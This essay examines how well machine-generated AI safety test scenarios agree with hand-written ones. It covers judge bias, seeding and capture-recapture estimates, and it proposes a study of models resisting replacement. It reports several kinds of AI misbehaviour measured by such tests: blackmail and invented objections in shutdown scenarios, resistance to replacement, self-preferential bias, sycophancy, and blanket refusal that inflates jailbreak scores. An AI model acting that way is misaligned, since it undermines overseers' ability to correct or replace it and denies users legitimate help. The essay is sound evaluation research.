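Zheng and colleagues caution that a model family may score badly on its own questions because it writes harder ones. This seems to explain part of Claude's result. The whole panel averaged about 86% on Claude's questions and 89% on the other designers', a 3-point difference that leaves about 6 points unexplained. The Claude figure comes from one model and 243 questions. The models that answered questions best were not reliably the best at writing them (the correlation was 0.37), so the strongest available model isn't necessarily the best generator.

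*Silencer* combines generators to reduce self-bias. The models share their lists of topics, paraphrase each other's questions and check each other's answers, and tests whose results differ from the combined results get less weight. With this method, the average correlation between scores on generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But because the weighting relies on agreement, a test could also lose weight for covering something the others had missed.

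### One model in several roles

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as the generator, simulated user and judge, and Jia and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same three roles in ForesightSafety-SAGE. If the same model also runs and judges the hand-written scenarios, any weakness it has as a simulated user or judge affects both sets of results.

The simulated user can strongly affect the results. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios for some of their model organisms, then had four models run them. One organism was supposed to grow more cheerful over a conversation. With GPT-5 as the simulated user, the organism scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points higher with the other three. A team that used only GPT-5 as the simulated user might have concluded from both hand-written and generated scenarios that the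 quirk was barely present.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge more directly by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined the judging prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved their agreement with the human scores. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, where it matters most for deciding whether a behavior is present.

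Even a perfect judge can score only the transcripts it receives. If a fifth of real situations involve harm that builds up slowly, and the target misbehaves in 30% of these and 5% of the rest, its true rate of misbehavior is 10%. But if neither set includes a slow-building scenario, a perfect judge will report 5% on both. Checking the judge against human scores would not reveal the problem, because the people would score the same transcripts.

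Adding more judges doesn't fix this, and it reduces ordinary scoring errors less than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of scenarios also applies to judges, and gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. These were deliberately ambiguous language tasks, and judges of blatant misconduct may do better.

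### Reviewers who keep what looks familiar

People usually decide which generated scenarios stay in a suite, and they may reject a valid scenario because it does not look like the failure they have in mind. If 10% of the generated scenarios are of an unfamiliar kind, and reviewers keep 30% of those but 80% of the familiar ones, the unfamiliar share of the final suite falls to 4%. It would then look as if the generator had produced little that the people who wrote the original examples hadn't already thought of.

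These figures are invented, and measuring the real effect would require the rejected scenarios. There is substantial room for such an effect, because filtering in ForesightSafety-SAGE removed 640 of 1,600 candidates, partly to keep each scenario within its intended risk category. A model did most of that filtering, using criteria that people had set.

Filtering for quality can also change the result. For one Bloom suite on self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues removed the runs that the judge rated as unrealistic or invalid, or in which it judged that the target had recognized the test. The elicitation rate rose slightly because those runs showed less of the behavior. Removing them was reasonable, but a filter that favors successful elicitation will also tend to favor the kinds of scenarios that researchers already know work.

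### Situations the authors had not considered

A generator can also produce tests its users did not think of. When Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom no examples of self-preferential bias, Claude Opus 4.1 produced a different kind of scenario, less closely tied to the system card's format of choosing among labeled items. They considered the scenario valid and concluded that generation without examples can reveal alternative ways to test a behavior.

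All four models tested showed less self-preference in the new format than in the original. The new format may be a weaker test, or the models may be less biased in most situations than the system card's format implies, in which case the lower rate is more informative. A researcher who chose the format with the higher elicitation rate would return to the original in either case. The example is also limited because it is a new way to test a known failure, not a new kind of failure.

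The target can also fail in ways nobody planned for, as when Claude Opus 4 invented technical objections in nostalgebraist's rewritten blackmail scenarios. Reading transcripts for any misconduct, not only the defined behavior, can therefore uncover some shared blind spots without new scenarios.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same *capture–recapture* method can be applied to kinds of failure. Let the human authors find n₁ types and the generator find n₂, with m types found by both. If the searches are independent, the generator should find the same share of the authors' types as it finds of all types, so m/n₁ = n₂/N, where N is the total. Rearranging gives:

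N = n₁·n₂/m

The table shows two possible results when the authors find 20 types and the generator finds 30.

| Types found by both | Estimated total | Types found by at least one | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 35 | 88% |
| 6 | 100 | 44 | 44% |

Seeding raises the overlap because the generator's prompt contains the authors' failure types. If the true total is 100 and seeding increases the overlap from 6 to 15, the two searches together find 35 types instead of 44, so their true coverage is 35%, but their apparent coverage doubles to 88%. An overlap of 15 requires a correlation of about 0.49 between what the two searches find, by the formula at the start of this section, which applies to joint discoveries as well as joint omissions.

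Smaller correlations matter too. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 for one set of cross-family pairs on a very different task. At that level, the overlap would be about 11 and the estimated total about 55. An unseeded generator that uses the authors' definition and was trained on the same published scenarios could easily produce an error of this size.

The estimate can be too low even when neither search influences the other, because some failures are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 100 failure types, 20 obvious and 80 obscure. The hand-written examples cover 60% of the obvious types and 10% of the obscure ones, or 20 in total. The generated examples cover 90% and 15%, or 30 in total. About 12 types appear in both sets, nearly all of them obvious, so the formula gives 50 instead of 100. Types that neither search could find do not affect the overlap.

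Some instructions raise the estimate instead. A list of themes already in use, like the one in ForesightSafety-SAGE's prompt, may steer a generator away from failure types the authors have covered. The overlap then falls and the estimated total rises, even though neither search has become more thorough. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides failures into types, since "blackmail" and "leaking secrets" might count as one type or two. When the overlap is small, the estimate is noisy. If the true total is 100 and the searches are fully independent, the overlap would usually be between 3 and 9, which gives estimates from 67 to 200.

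## What have tests without the original examples, or with different ones, found?

A test generated without the original scenarios can corroborate them only if it can detect the behavior. Gupta and colleagues checked this for Bloom with ten model organisms, each a Claude model whose system prompt told it to show a quirk, such as flattering users, bonding with them emotionally or attributing moral worth to objects. They tested each organism and the same model without the instruction, both with and without example transcripts from the organism. They ran three suites of 50 runs for each combination, or 6,000 runs in total. They hid the instruction from the models that ran and judged the conversations.

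Without examples, Bloom succeeded with nine of the ten organisms, and adding examples did not noticeably widen the gap in scores. This is the best available evidence that a generator can work without examples, although the generator and the organism had the same description of the quirk.

Telling two such models apart is also easy, and a suite can do it while measuring the behavior's frequency badly. One organism had instructions to be optimistic in certain contexts. In a suite with examples, 24% of its runs scored 7 to 9 for the quirk and 60% scored 1 to 3. Bloom still separated it from the ordinary model, which hardly showed the quirk. Either the instruction took effect only sometimes or many scenarios failed to bring out the quirk, and the separation test cannot show which. Examples might therefore change the measured rate substantially without affecting whether a suite passes.

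Self-promotion was the only quirk on which Bloom failed to distinguish the organism from the ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the organism did. According to Bloom's summary of one suite, the ordinary model did so "when explicitly prompted". Almost any model may promote itself somewhat when asked to compare itself with human experts, so the questions could partly explain the high baseline.

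The experiment included no hand-authored scenarios, so it leaves open whether Bloom's results would match those of a test that a person wrote.

### From no examples to four

Gupta and colleagues' study of self-preferential bias comes closer to answering that question, because it started from an existing test in Anthropic's system card. They gave the generator zero to four examples in the card's format, in which the target model chooses among items and one is marked as its own. A single example raised the measured bias of all four Claude models. Further examples added little, probably because the generator had already learned their shared format from the first.

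The new tests also kept the format when the examples were ordinary conversations and the tests took place in a simulated environment. The target often had to fetch the items with a software tool before ranking them, and it favored itself about as much as before.

Without examples, the generator wrote different tests. In one, the target ranked three anonymous research abstracts, including one that described a training method similar to Claude's. In another, it compared three Python programs for the same search task, including one written in Claude's coding style. A model has to recognize its own style or methods before it can knowingly favor them, so a low score could mean that the model is fair or that it did not notice which item resembled its own work. But not every scenario hid the connection. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the conflict of interest more often as it reasoned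 longer also used no examples.

The scoring makes the two formats harder to compare. Gupta and colleagues counted any self-selection as bias, whatever the model's reason. A model choosing at random would pick its own item a third of the time from three options and a fifth of the time from five. Changing the number of options could therefore change the measured rate even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

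The Kendall's W of 0.66 for these runs comes from adding up each model's ranks across all the settings and measuring how far apart the totals are. With m settings and n models, the formula is:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. The totals are further apart when the rankings are more consistent. The reported p-value was 0.02, meaning that five unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 2% of the time.

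This result is easy to misread as agreement between the tests with and without examples. The p-value fits a calculation that pools all five settings, and four of those five included examples. Quite different patterns can produce similar values:

| Pattern across the five settings | W |
|---|---|
| All five rankings are identical | 1 |
| The four rankings with examples are identical, and the one without is unrelated to them | 0.68 |
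| Claude Sonnet 4.5 is always least biased, and the other three models have no consistent order | 0.60 |
| The four rankings with examples are identical, and the one without is their exact reverse | 0.36 |

So even if the zero-example test had produced an unrelated ranking, W could have been slightly above the reported value, and the p-value would still have rounded to 0.02. The third row also matters because Gupta and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 came last in nearly all configurations. If it came last in all five of these settings, that alone would account for most of the 0.66, and the order of the other three models would be close to random.

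Answering this directly would require comparing the zero-example ranking with the ranking from each other setting. Four of the ten possible pairs of settings include the zero-example test, and only one compares zero examples with four. Even that comparison would cover only four models from one company.

### Working from a written description

Capability tests offer evidence from more models. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a generator that receives only a written statement of what the test should measure. The team wrote such statements for parts of three human-made tests: MATH (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). GPT-4o mini wrote 500 multiple-choice questions for each statement. Twelve models then took the generated and human-made tests.

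The table gives the correlation between the models' scores. With plain prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote the questions without BenchMaker's additional steps. For the last column, the team had GPT-4o reword each statement, generated a second test by plain prompting, and compared the two generated tests.

| Human-made test | BenchMaker and human-made | Plain prompting and human-made | Two plainly prompted tests |
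|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.935 | 0.687 | 0.991 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.967 | 0.850 | 0.989 |
| HellaSwag | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.979 |

The MATH row shows that agreement between generated tests can be misleading. Two plainly prompted tests agreed almost perfectly, so a researcher who had only those two would have seen no sign of a problem, but tests of that kind matched the human-made test much less well. The same generator wrote the two tests from statements with the same meaning, so they presumably shared the same flaws.

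BenchMaker's higher correlations show that a generator can reproduce the original questions' results without seeing those questions, and that a weak generator can cause poor agreement. On MATH, steps to vary the questions raised the correlation from 0.687 to 0.778. Having the model check its work and resolve conflicts between its answers raised it to 0.838. The last gains came from making the questions harder, partly by showing the generator its own hardest questions and asking for harder ones. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.687 across twelve models is wide, about 0.19 to 0.90, but BenchMaker did better than plain prompting on all three tests.

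There are reasons to discount the high figures. The twelve models ranged from small chatbots to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus, so differences in general ability may account for much of the agreement. Yuan and colleagues also used agreement with human-made tests as one of ten criteria for assessing the method, so they could see which steps improved it. The original questions may have been in GPT-4o mini's training data, although the statements did not mention MMLU-Pro and the generated questions used noticeably different vocabulary.

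A larger problem is that the result may not extend to misbehavior. A generator can check its answer to a mathematics question by solving the problem again, but it has no such check for a blackmail scenario, which must also be believable and give the target a reason to misbehave. BenchMaker's success makes it plausible that a careful generator working from a description could match hand-written scenarios, but nobody has shown that the correlations would be as high.

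### Fresh scenarios after training

Researchers can also compare two tests by checking whether both show the same change in a model. This avoids some of the problem with ranking very different models, because each model is its own baseline. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in documents. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks per failure, without seeing the test questions.

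The team then tested the best methods with Petri. Petri's auditor had instructions to invent a fresh scenario for the behavior the benchmarks measured, and not to reuse a known template. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The team had not used the Petri results to choose the methods, so selection cannot explain the improvement.

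In this case, results on the benchmarks and the fresh scenarios changed in the same direction, although the two shared no scenarios or format. The audits still used the benchmarks' definition of each failure, since the auditor was testing for the same behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so any weakness it had could have affected the results before and after training.

The two kinds of test agreed less well on which training method was best. For deception and prompt injection (the hidden-instruction failure), Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and ran 100 audits on each of four methods from different points in each ranking. The audit scores below run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

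| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| At or near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks distinguished bad methods from decent ones, but among methods that scored above the middle, higher benchmark scores came with little or no improvement in the audits. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, which they cannot distinguish with their data. The benchmarks may have reached the limit of what they could measure, the small models may have been near the safest behavior they could learn, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect.

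The benchmarks and audits disagreed more clearly in two further runs, in which the team restricted the agents to methods that a judge model considered novel. For sycophancy, the winning method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely safer than no training. For power-seeking, the winning method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audits. These were single runs, but they show that models with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently in new situations.

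The strongest warning comes from training against a single test. On one prompt-injection benchmark, the agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two untargeted benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses disguised harmful requests. The agents improved scores on whichever benchmark they targeted, but the winning methods' average change on untargeted benchmarks was close to zero.

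Tests of the same failure can therefore give different results once someone trains against one of them. If a developer had trained a model against the blackmail scenario and then tested it on close variations, results on both might have improved for the same superficial reason. New scenarios would be more likely to show that the improvement was narrow.

A model that refuses nearly everything will look safer on any jailbreak test, even one whose scenarios are independent of the original examples. On HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore instructed the judge in their jailbreak audits not to reward blanket refusal.

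### Changing the generator, or mixing origins

Researchers can also keep the instructions and change which model writes the scenarios. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested how well models give emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30 scenarios on each of four subjects, including loneliness and relationship trouble. GPT-5.4 wrote 30 on each of three others: grief, trauma and identity crises. Across all seven subjects, new Claude versions improved mainly on the cognitive side of support, and new Gemini versions mainly on the emotional side.

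Huang and colleagues used two generators to check robustness, but no subject had scenarios from both. If the patterns had differed between the two groups of subjects, it would have been unclear whether the generator or the subject was responsible. This matters less because the patterns held when both changed, although the two effects could have cancelled out. Having each generator write all seven sets would have shown the generator's effect directly, but it would have required 420 scenarios instead of 210.

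The two generators also worked from nearly identical prompts, and the team screened their scenarios with the same quality criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge for all seven subjects. The comparison therefore tests whether the results depended on which generator wrote the scenarios, but it can't rule out an effect of the shared instructions or judging.

In another check, Huang and colleagues varied the model that played the user. GPT-5 had scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale, at holding back unwanted advice. When models from three different families played the user, the drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points. GPT-5 did worse every time, but the size of the decline varied considerably.

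Huang and colleagues also applied their scoring rubric to 74 real conversations between people seeking support and people giving it. The main judge's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three judges from other model families. Because the judges were scoring what human supporters had said, this shows that different judges apply the rubric similarly to real text. It doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their findings about models are not a quirk of generated conversations, since the tested models never answered the people in the real ones. To test that conclusion, a researcher could give the models the opening of each real conversation, score their replies, and compare the scores with those from the generated scenarios.

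Petrova and Burden's benchmark has much of the data needed to compare scores by scenario origin. Its 904 scenarios come from Bloom, Petri and human authors. Each scenario's metadata includes its origin, and the team has released the scores for individual scenarios. The paper doesn't report how many scenarios came from each source or how the 24 models scored on each source's scenarios.

An analyst could compare scores by scenario source without running a model again, but would have to do so within each behavior, because a simple average for each source would mislead. If people wrote most of the privacy scenarios and Bloom wrote most of those about accepting correction, the hand-written set would look harder because models did much worse on privacy. Each behavior has about 24 scenarios, or eight per source if the sources contributed equally, so the analyst would need to pool the differences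 over many behaviors to get a precise result.

The human review of the machine-written scenarios could also affect the outcome, because the reviewers considered difficulty among other criteria. If they dropped scenarios that seemed too easy, the remaining ones would resemble the hand-written set more closely than the generator's original output did.

### What a failure to agree can mean

No published study appears to compare one set of hand-authored agentic scenarios with two generated suites, one seeded from that set and one unseeded. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with zero to four examples is the nearest equivalent, but it involved single-turn choices between items.

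If someone ran such a study and the unseeded suite gave different results from the originals, the difference would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of runs of a hand-written scenario, but misbehaves in 10% of runs of an unseeded suite on self-preservation. The original may contain an artifact, such as a passage that pushes the model toward blackmail. The new scenarios may instead test something else, or test the right thing too weakly.

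Weak elicitation alone could produce these numbers. If the model misbehaves 80% of the time when it has a real motive and opportunity, but only one generated scenario in eight provides both, the suite's rate will be 10%. The rate would also be 10% if every scenario provided both and the model misbehaved in one of every ten. Someone would have to read the scenarios and count the real opportunities to tell these cases apart.

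This possibility weakens disagreement more than it weakens agreement. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, a model with the general tendency misbehaves in 90% of scenarios without the original's feature, and a model that only reacts to that feature misbehaves in 10%. Good behavior in such a scenario then favors the feature as the explanation by a factor of 9. If the new scenarios are so weak that even the model with the tendency misbehaves in only 30% of them, good behavior favors the feature by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while misbehavior still favors the tendency by 0.3/0.1, or 3. An unseeded suite that finds the behavior can be useful evidence even if its scenarios are mediocre, but failure to find it is weak evidence until someone has shown that the suite can.

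One way to show that a suite can detect a behavior is to run it on a model organism, a model known to have that behavior. If the suite detects self-preservation in the model organism but finds little in the target, weak scenarios become a less likely explanation. The organism's behavior must not be too obvious, however, because a model instructed to resist shutdown at every opportunity may do so in scenarios that would never provoke a model with a subtler tendency.

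Two suites can use the same name and test different things. In Petrova and Burden's benchmark, one self-preservation scenario is a question to the target about whether it would want its developers to remove a kill switch. Bloom's self-preservation benchmark puts the target in a simulated environment where it can act against its own replacement. A model could support the kill switch in conversation and still resist replacement when it can, and both results would be correct. The term "self-preferential bias" also varies in meaning. Petrova and Burden use it for bias toward the model's "own continuation", while Gupta and colleagues use it for a model favoring itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally. A model could therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on the other without either result counting against the other.

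## How can a study test agreement without building it in?

The design below varies only the seed, to measure how much seeding contributes to agreement on the claim that models resist being replaced. It is a worked proposal, and all its results are illustrative.

### Four kinds of seed and two generators

Everyone in the study uses the same written definition of resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a suitable one in a scoring rubric for models that learn they will be shut down or replaced. Pleading, arguing, stalling, bargaining and asking for a backup copy count as resistance. Sadness or a friendly farewell doesn't, but a real attempt to avoid the shutdown counts even if it's politely worded. The judge should also record whether the target did anything harmful, because a model that argues openly is less dangerous than one that resorts to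 blackmail.

A first team writes 24 scenarios from the definition, without trying them on the target models. These are the originals. Two generators from different developers then write new scenarios under four conditions:

| Seed condition | What the generator receives besides the definition |
|---|---|
| Original examples | One of the first team's 24 scenarios at a time |
| Second team's examples | One of 24 scenarios by people who have not seen the first team's work |
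| Real incidents | An account of one of 24 real cases in which an organization replaced an AI model or other software |
| Description only | Nothing, so it begins by inventing 24 premises |

Documented cases of a model resisting replacement may be too rare to fill the third condition, so most of the incidents would be ordinary replacements. Petrova and Burden also based some of their hand-written scenarios on documented incidents.

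Each generator writes three scenarios per seed or premise. That makes 72 scenarios in each of the eight combinations of seed and generator, and 576 in total. Because each prompt contains only one example, researchers can trace every scenario to its source.

Six target models are run on each generated scenario twice and on each hand-written scenario, from either team, ten times. The models that simulate the environment and judge the transcripts stay the same throughout. Neither generator should be a target, because in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), models that wrote and judged their own translation tests ranked themselves higher than their peers ranked them.

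Two further models serve as controls. The first is a model organism that resists replacement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes suitable models, which were trained to argue against shutdown by pointing to losses such as unfinished work. In one example, the model argued clearly for its own survival but did not refuse or deceive anyone, so its resistance is subtler than that of a model told to resist at every opportunity. The second is a clean baseline, the same starting model trained to accept replacement gracefully. A suite is a weak test if it detects little resistance in the model organism, and its scoring is probably too strict if it detects much in the clean baseline.

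### Why more runs can't replace more scenarios

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use particular people, faces or words to represent a category. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that a study with one stimulus per category has a functional sample size of one, however many participants it has. They describe research on whether jurors find children less credible than adults. Most studies compared one child with one adult, and their results conflicted. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 witnesses from each of three age groups, credibility varied much more within the groups than between them. Two witnesses per group would not have been enough, because even with no real difference between children and adults, both children would outrank both adults, or the reverse, one time in three.

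Test questions for AI models can vary just as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses eight questions to compare a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Their alignment scores differed by 32.1 points on the question "What is your wish?" and by 2.1 points on a question about being fed up with a husband. Repeating either question more times would not have revealed the result on the other.

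Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, recommend an analysis that treats the stimuli as a sample from all those the researchers might have used. The margin of error then accounts for chance differences in which stimuli they chose. Their *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017) shows that when the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants increases the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit. In one example, with a medium-sized effect and highly variable stimuli, the limit is about 20% with eight stimuli and 70% with 32.

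The same reasoning applies to the replacement study. Suppose that resistance rates have a standard deviation of 25 points from seed to seed and another 25 points among scenarios from the same seed, and that single runs add 35 points of noise. For a condition with S seeds, N scenarios and R runs in total, the variance of the average rate is:

25²/S + 25²/N + 35²/R

The difference between two conditions has twice this variance. The table gives the 95% margin of error for that difference, in percentage points, when six targets are tested on every scenario.

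| Seeds per condition | Scenarios per condition | Runs per scenario and target | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 2 | ±21.0 |
| 12 | 144 | 20 | ±20.8 |
| 12 | 288 | 2 | ±20.5 |
| 24 | 144 | 2 | ±15.5 |

Running ten times as many runs or doubling the number of scenarios written from the same seeds barely helps. Doubling the number of seeds helps much more, so each team writes 24 seeds.

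A pilot study can replace these assumed values with estimates. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method, *generalizability theory*, which measures how much each source adds to the variation and then predicts the reliability of larger designs. Enlarging one part of a design can help much more than enlarging another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a measurement taken from models' internal activations. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to 0.021, but unlimited variety in the text around the items would have raised it to 0.541.

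Nobody draws scenarios at random from a list of all possible ones, so treating them as a random sample is an approximation. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations for an effect, that five to ten are often enough, and that the average matters less than whether the stimuli give consistent results. This is good advice for finding out why models resist replacement, but the claim here is also about how often they do, and five scenarios give a very imprecise estimate of that.

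### The drop in agreement

For each target model, let H be the resistance rate on the originals, O the rate on the suite seeded with them, and X the rate on another suite. The study's main result is the drop in agreement between the two suites:

|H − X| − |H − O|

If H is higher than both O and X, this simplifies to O − X. Noise in measuring H then cancels out, but the choice of originals still affects O.

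Suppose the study produced these rates, averaged over the six targets. The clean baseline resists in 3% of runs on every set.

| Scenarios | Generator A | Generator B | Average | Gap from originals | Drop in agreement | Model organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | – | 60% | – | – | 95% |
| Original examples | 56% | 52% | 54% | 6 | – | 90% |
| Second team's examples | 38% | 34% | 36% | 24 | 18 | 85% |
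| Real incidents | 30% | 26% | 28% | 32 | 26 | 70% |
| Description only | 24% | 16% | 20% | 40 | 34 | 45% |

A study with only the first two rows would report a close match, 60% against 54%. The other suites show that much of the match depended on the examples. The smallest drop, 18 points, is only slightly larger than the 15.5-point margin of error.

The description-only suite has the largest drop, but it also detects resistance in fewer than half of the organism's runs. To allow for this, an analyst can rescale each suite's scores so that the clean baseline scores 0 and the organism scores 100. The targets then score 59 on the suite seeded with the originals, 40 on the second team's, 37 on the incidents and 40 on the description-only suite. The last three scores are close, so weak scenarios could explain why the description-only rate is so much lower than the second team's. The rescaling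 assumes that a weak scenario reduces resistance by the same proportion in the organism and the targets, so the original rates belong in the report too.

If the targets resist in 42% of runs on the second team's own scenarios, the generators lower the rate by 6 points whichever team's examples they receive. Most of the remaining difference then comes from what the two teams wrote.

Other patterns would lead to different conclusions:

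| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All four suites match the originals, and all detect the organism | The resistance does not depend on the originals' framing |
| Only the suite seeded with the originals matches them, but all four detect the organism | The agreement comes mainly from inherited framing |
| Both teams' suites match the originals, and the others barely detect the organism | The result holds across two teams, and the other suites are too weak to test it |
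| Every suite except the real-incident one matches, and that one detects the organism | Writers and generators share an idea of replacement that is more provocative than the real thing |
| Even the suite seeded with the originals fails to match them | The generators lost whatever caused the behavior |
| The two generators give very different results from the same seeds | The generator's habits strongly affect the rate, and the study needs more generators |
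| The clean baseline often resists | The judge or the definition counts ordinary conduct as resistance |

The first result would be the strongest support for the claim, but could not rule out a blind spot or a judging error common to every set. The researchers should decide how large a drop counts as important before seeing any results. Laddha and colleagues similarly wrote down their findings from one model family before testing them on two others, and checked patterns found in half their scenarios on the other half.

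### Planted features and left-out seeds

Researchers can measure copying directly by planting a detail that should not affect the result. Suppose 12 of the 24 original examples mention an office fire drill. The generators write 72 scenarios from those 12 examples and 72 from the other 12. A drill or an alarm appears in 25 scenarios from the first set and one from the second. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a carry-over rate of about 33%. Running the originals with and without the drill would confirm that it doesn't affect the result.

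A search for the words "fire drill" could miss subtler copying. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but a model with the secret word "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A second model, shown two stories and a word, matched the word to the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most of the writing models strayed so far from it that the second model usually chose the wrong story.

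The replacement study can use the same test by giving a reader two scenarios and asking which one came from a seed with the drill. Accuracy well above or well below 50% would show that the drill had influenced the writing. So an instruction not to copy the examples may change how they influence a suite without making the suite independent of them. The size of the effect could differ, though, because a seed scenario is very different from a secret word.

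Leaving out one seed at a time shows how much each one affects the result. Every scenario comes from a single seed, so an analyst only has to remove that seed's scenarios and recalculate the rate. With three seeds whose suites average 95%, 40% and 27%, the overall rate is 54%, but it falls to about 34% without the first. With 24 seeds and the same overall rate, no single seed can change the average by more than about 2 points, so the analyst should look for a pattern across seeds. If removing any of eight seeds lowers the rate by 1.6 points and removing any of the other 16 raises it by 0.8, targets resist in about 90% of runs descended from the eight and 36% of the rest. The analyst should then read the eight to find out what they have in common.

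### Removing a suspected cause

Suppose all eight seeds contain a passage telling the model to consider what its situation means for its goals, as in the blackmail scenario that nostalgebraist edited. The generators kept the passage in 45 of the 48 scenarios they wrote from them, a carry-over rate of 94%, compared with 33% for the fire drill.

The researchers delete the passage from those scenarios and rerun them. As a control, they also delete a neutral passage of similar length from separate copies. If resistance falls from 90% to 38% without the original passage but stays near 90% in the control, the passage explains most of the excess. The suite's overall rate then falls from 54% to about 37%, almost the same as the second team's 36%.

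Researchers should make these deletions by hand, because Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom cannot guarantee a change of exactly one word between two tests. Researchers should also make the deletions in the originals, since the effect of a passage can depend on the other pressures in the scenario.

### Do the suites test the same behavior?

Three raters read each scenario without knowing its seed or generator. They judge whether the target learns that it will be replaced, whether it has a way to resist, and whether resisting would meet the definition. A few scenarios about other behaviors, mixed in, show whether the raters are paying attention. Petrova and Burden ran a rating study of similar scale, with 100 participants who had AI expertise and five raters per scenario, but it tested realism.

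Suppose the raters accept 138 of the 144 scenarios seeded with the originals, but only 96 of the 144 description-only scenarios. If nearly all the resistance on the description-only suite came from those 96, the resistance rate among them would be about 30%, compared with 20% for the full suite. That would help explain why the suite detected the organism so poorly. The study should report results with and without the rejected scenarios, because raters may also reject valid situations that look unfamiliar.

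### What a generator already knows

Asking a generator to ignore what it learned in training only partly works. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts telling models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The prompts worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about later facts, but only 19.2% when the later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. Two reasoning models did much better on indirect questions, at roughly 48–72%, so newer generators may do better still.

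A generator told to ignore the published blackmail scenario might leave out the affair but keep the trapped agent and the compromised executive, so it is safer to keep the new originals offline until both generators have finished. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares this to an exam. A good score on questions that were also the homework could come from either memory or understanding, so new questions give better evidence of understanding.

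The first team and the generators may still draw on the same older sources. A study could reduce this overlap by recruiting the second team from people who replace software for a living and have not worked on AI safety.

### Cost

The full design requires 9,216 runs on generated scenarios and 3,840 on hand-written ones, including the two control models. The total of 13,056 is about two-thirds of the number used for Bloom's published benchmarks. People's time may be a greater obstacle than the number of runs. Two teams have to write 48 scenarios, someone has to document 24 incidents, and three raters would need a combined 94 hours or so to rate all 624 generated and hand-written scenarios at three minutes each.

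A smaller study could use one generator and only the two teams' examples. It would need 2,304 runs on generated scenarios. Its margin of error would be ±16.7 points, only slightly wider than the full design's ±15.5, because it keeps all 24 seeds per condition. It could still detect the 18-point drop, but it could not show whether another generator would give the same result. If the budget is tight, cutting runs or scenarios per seed does less harm than cutting seeds.

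### When seeding is the right choice

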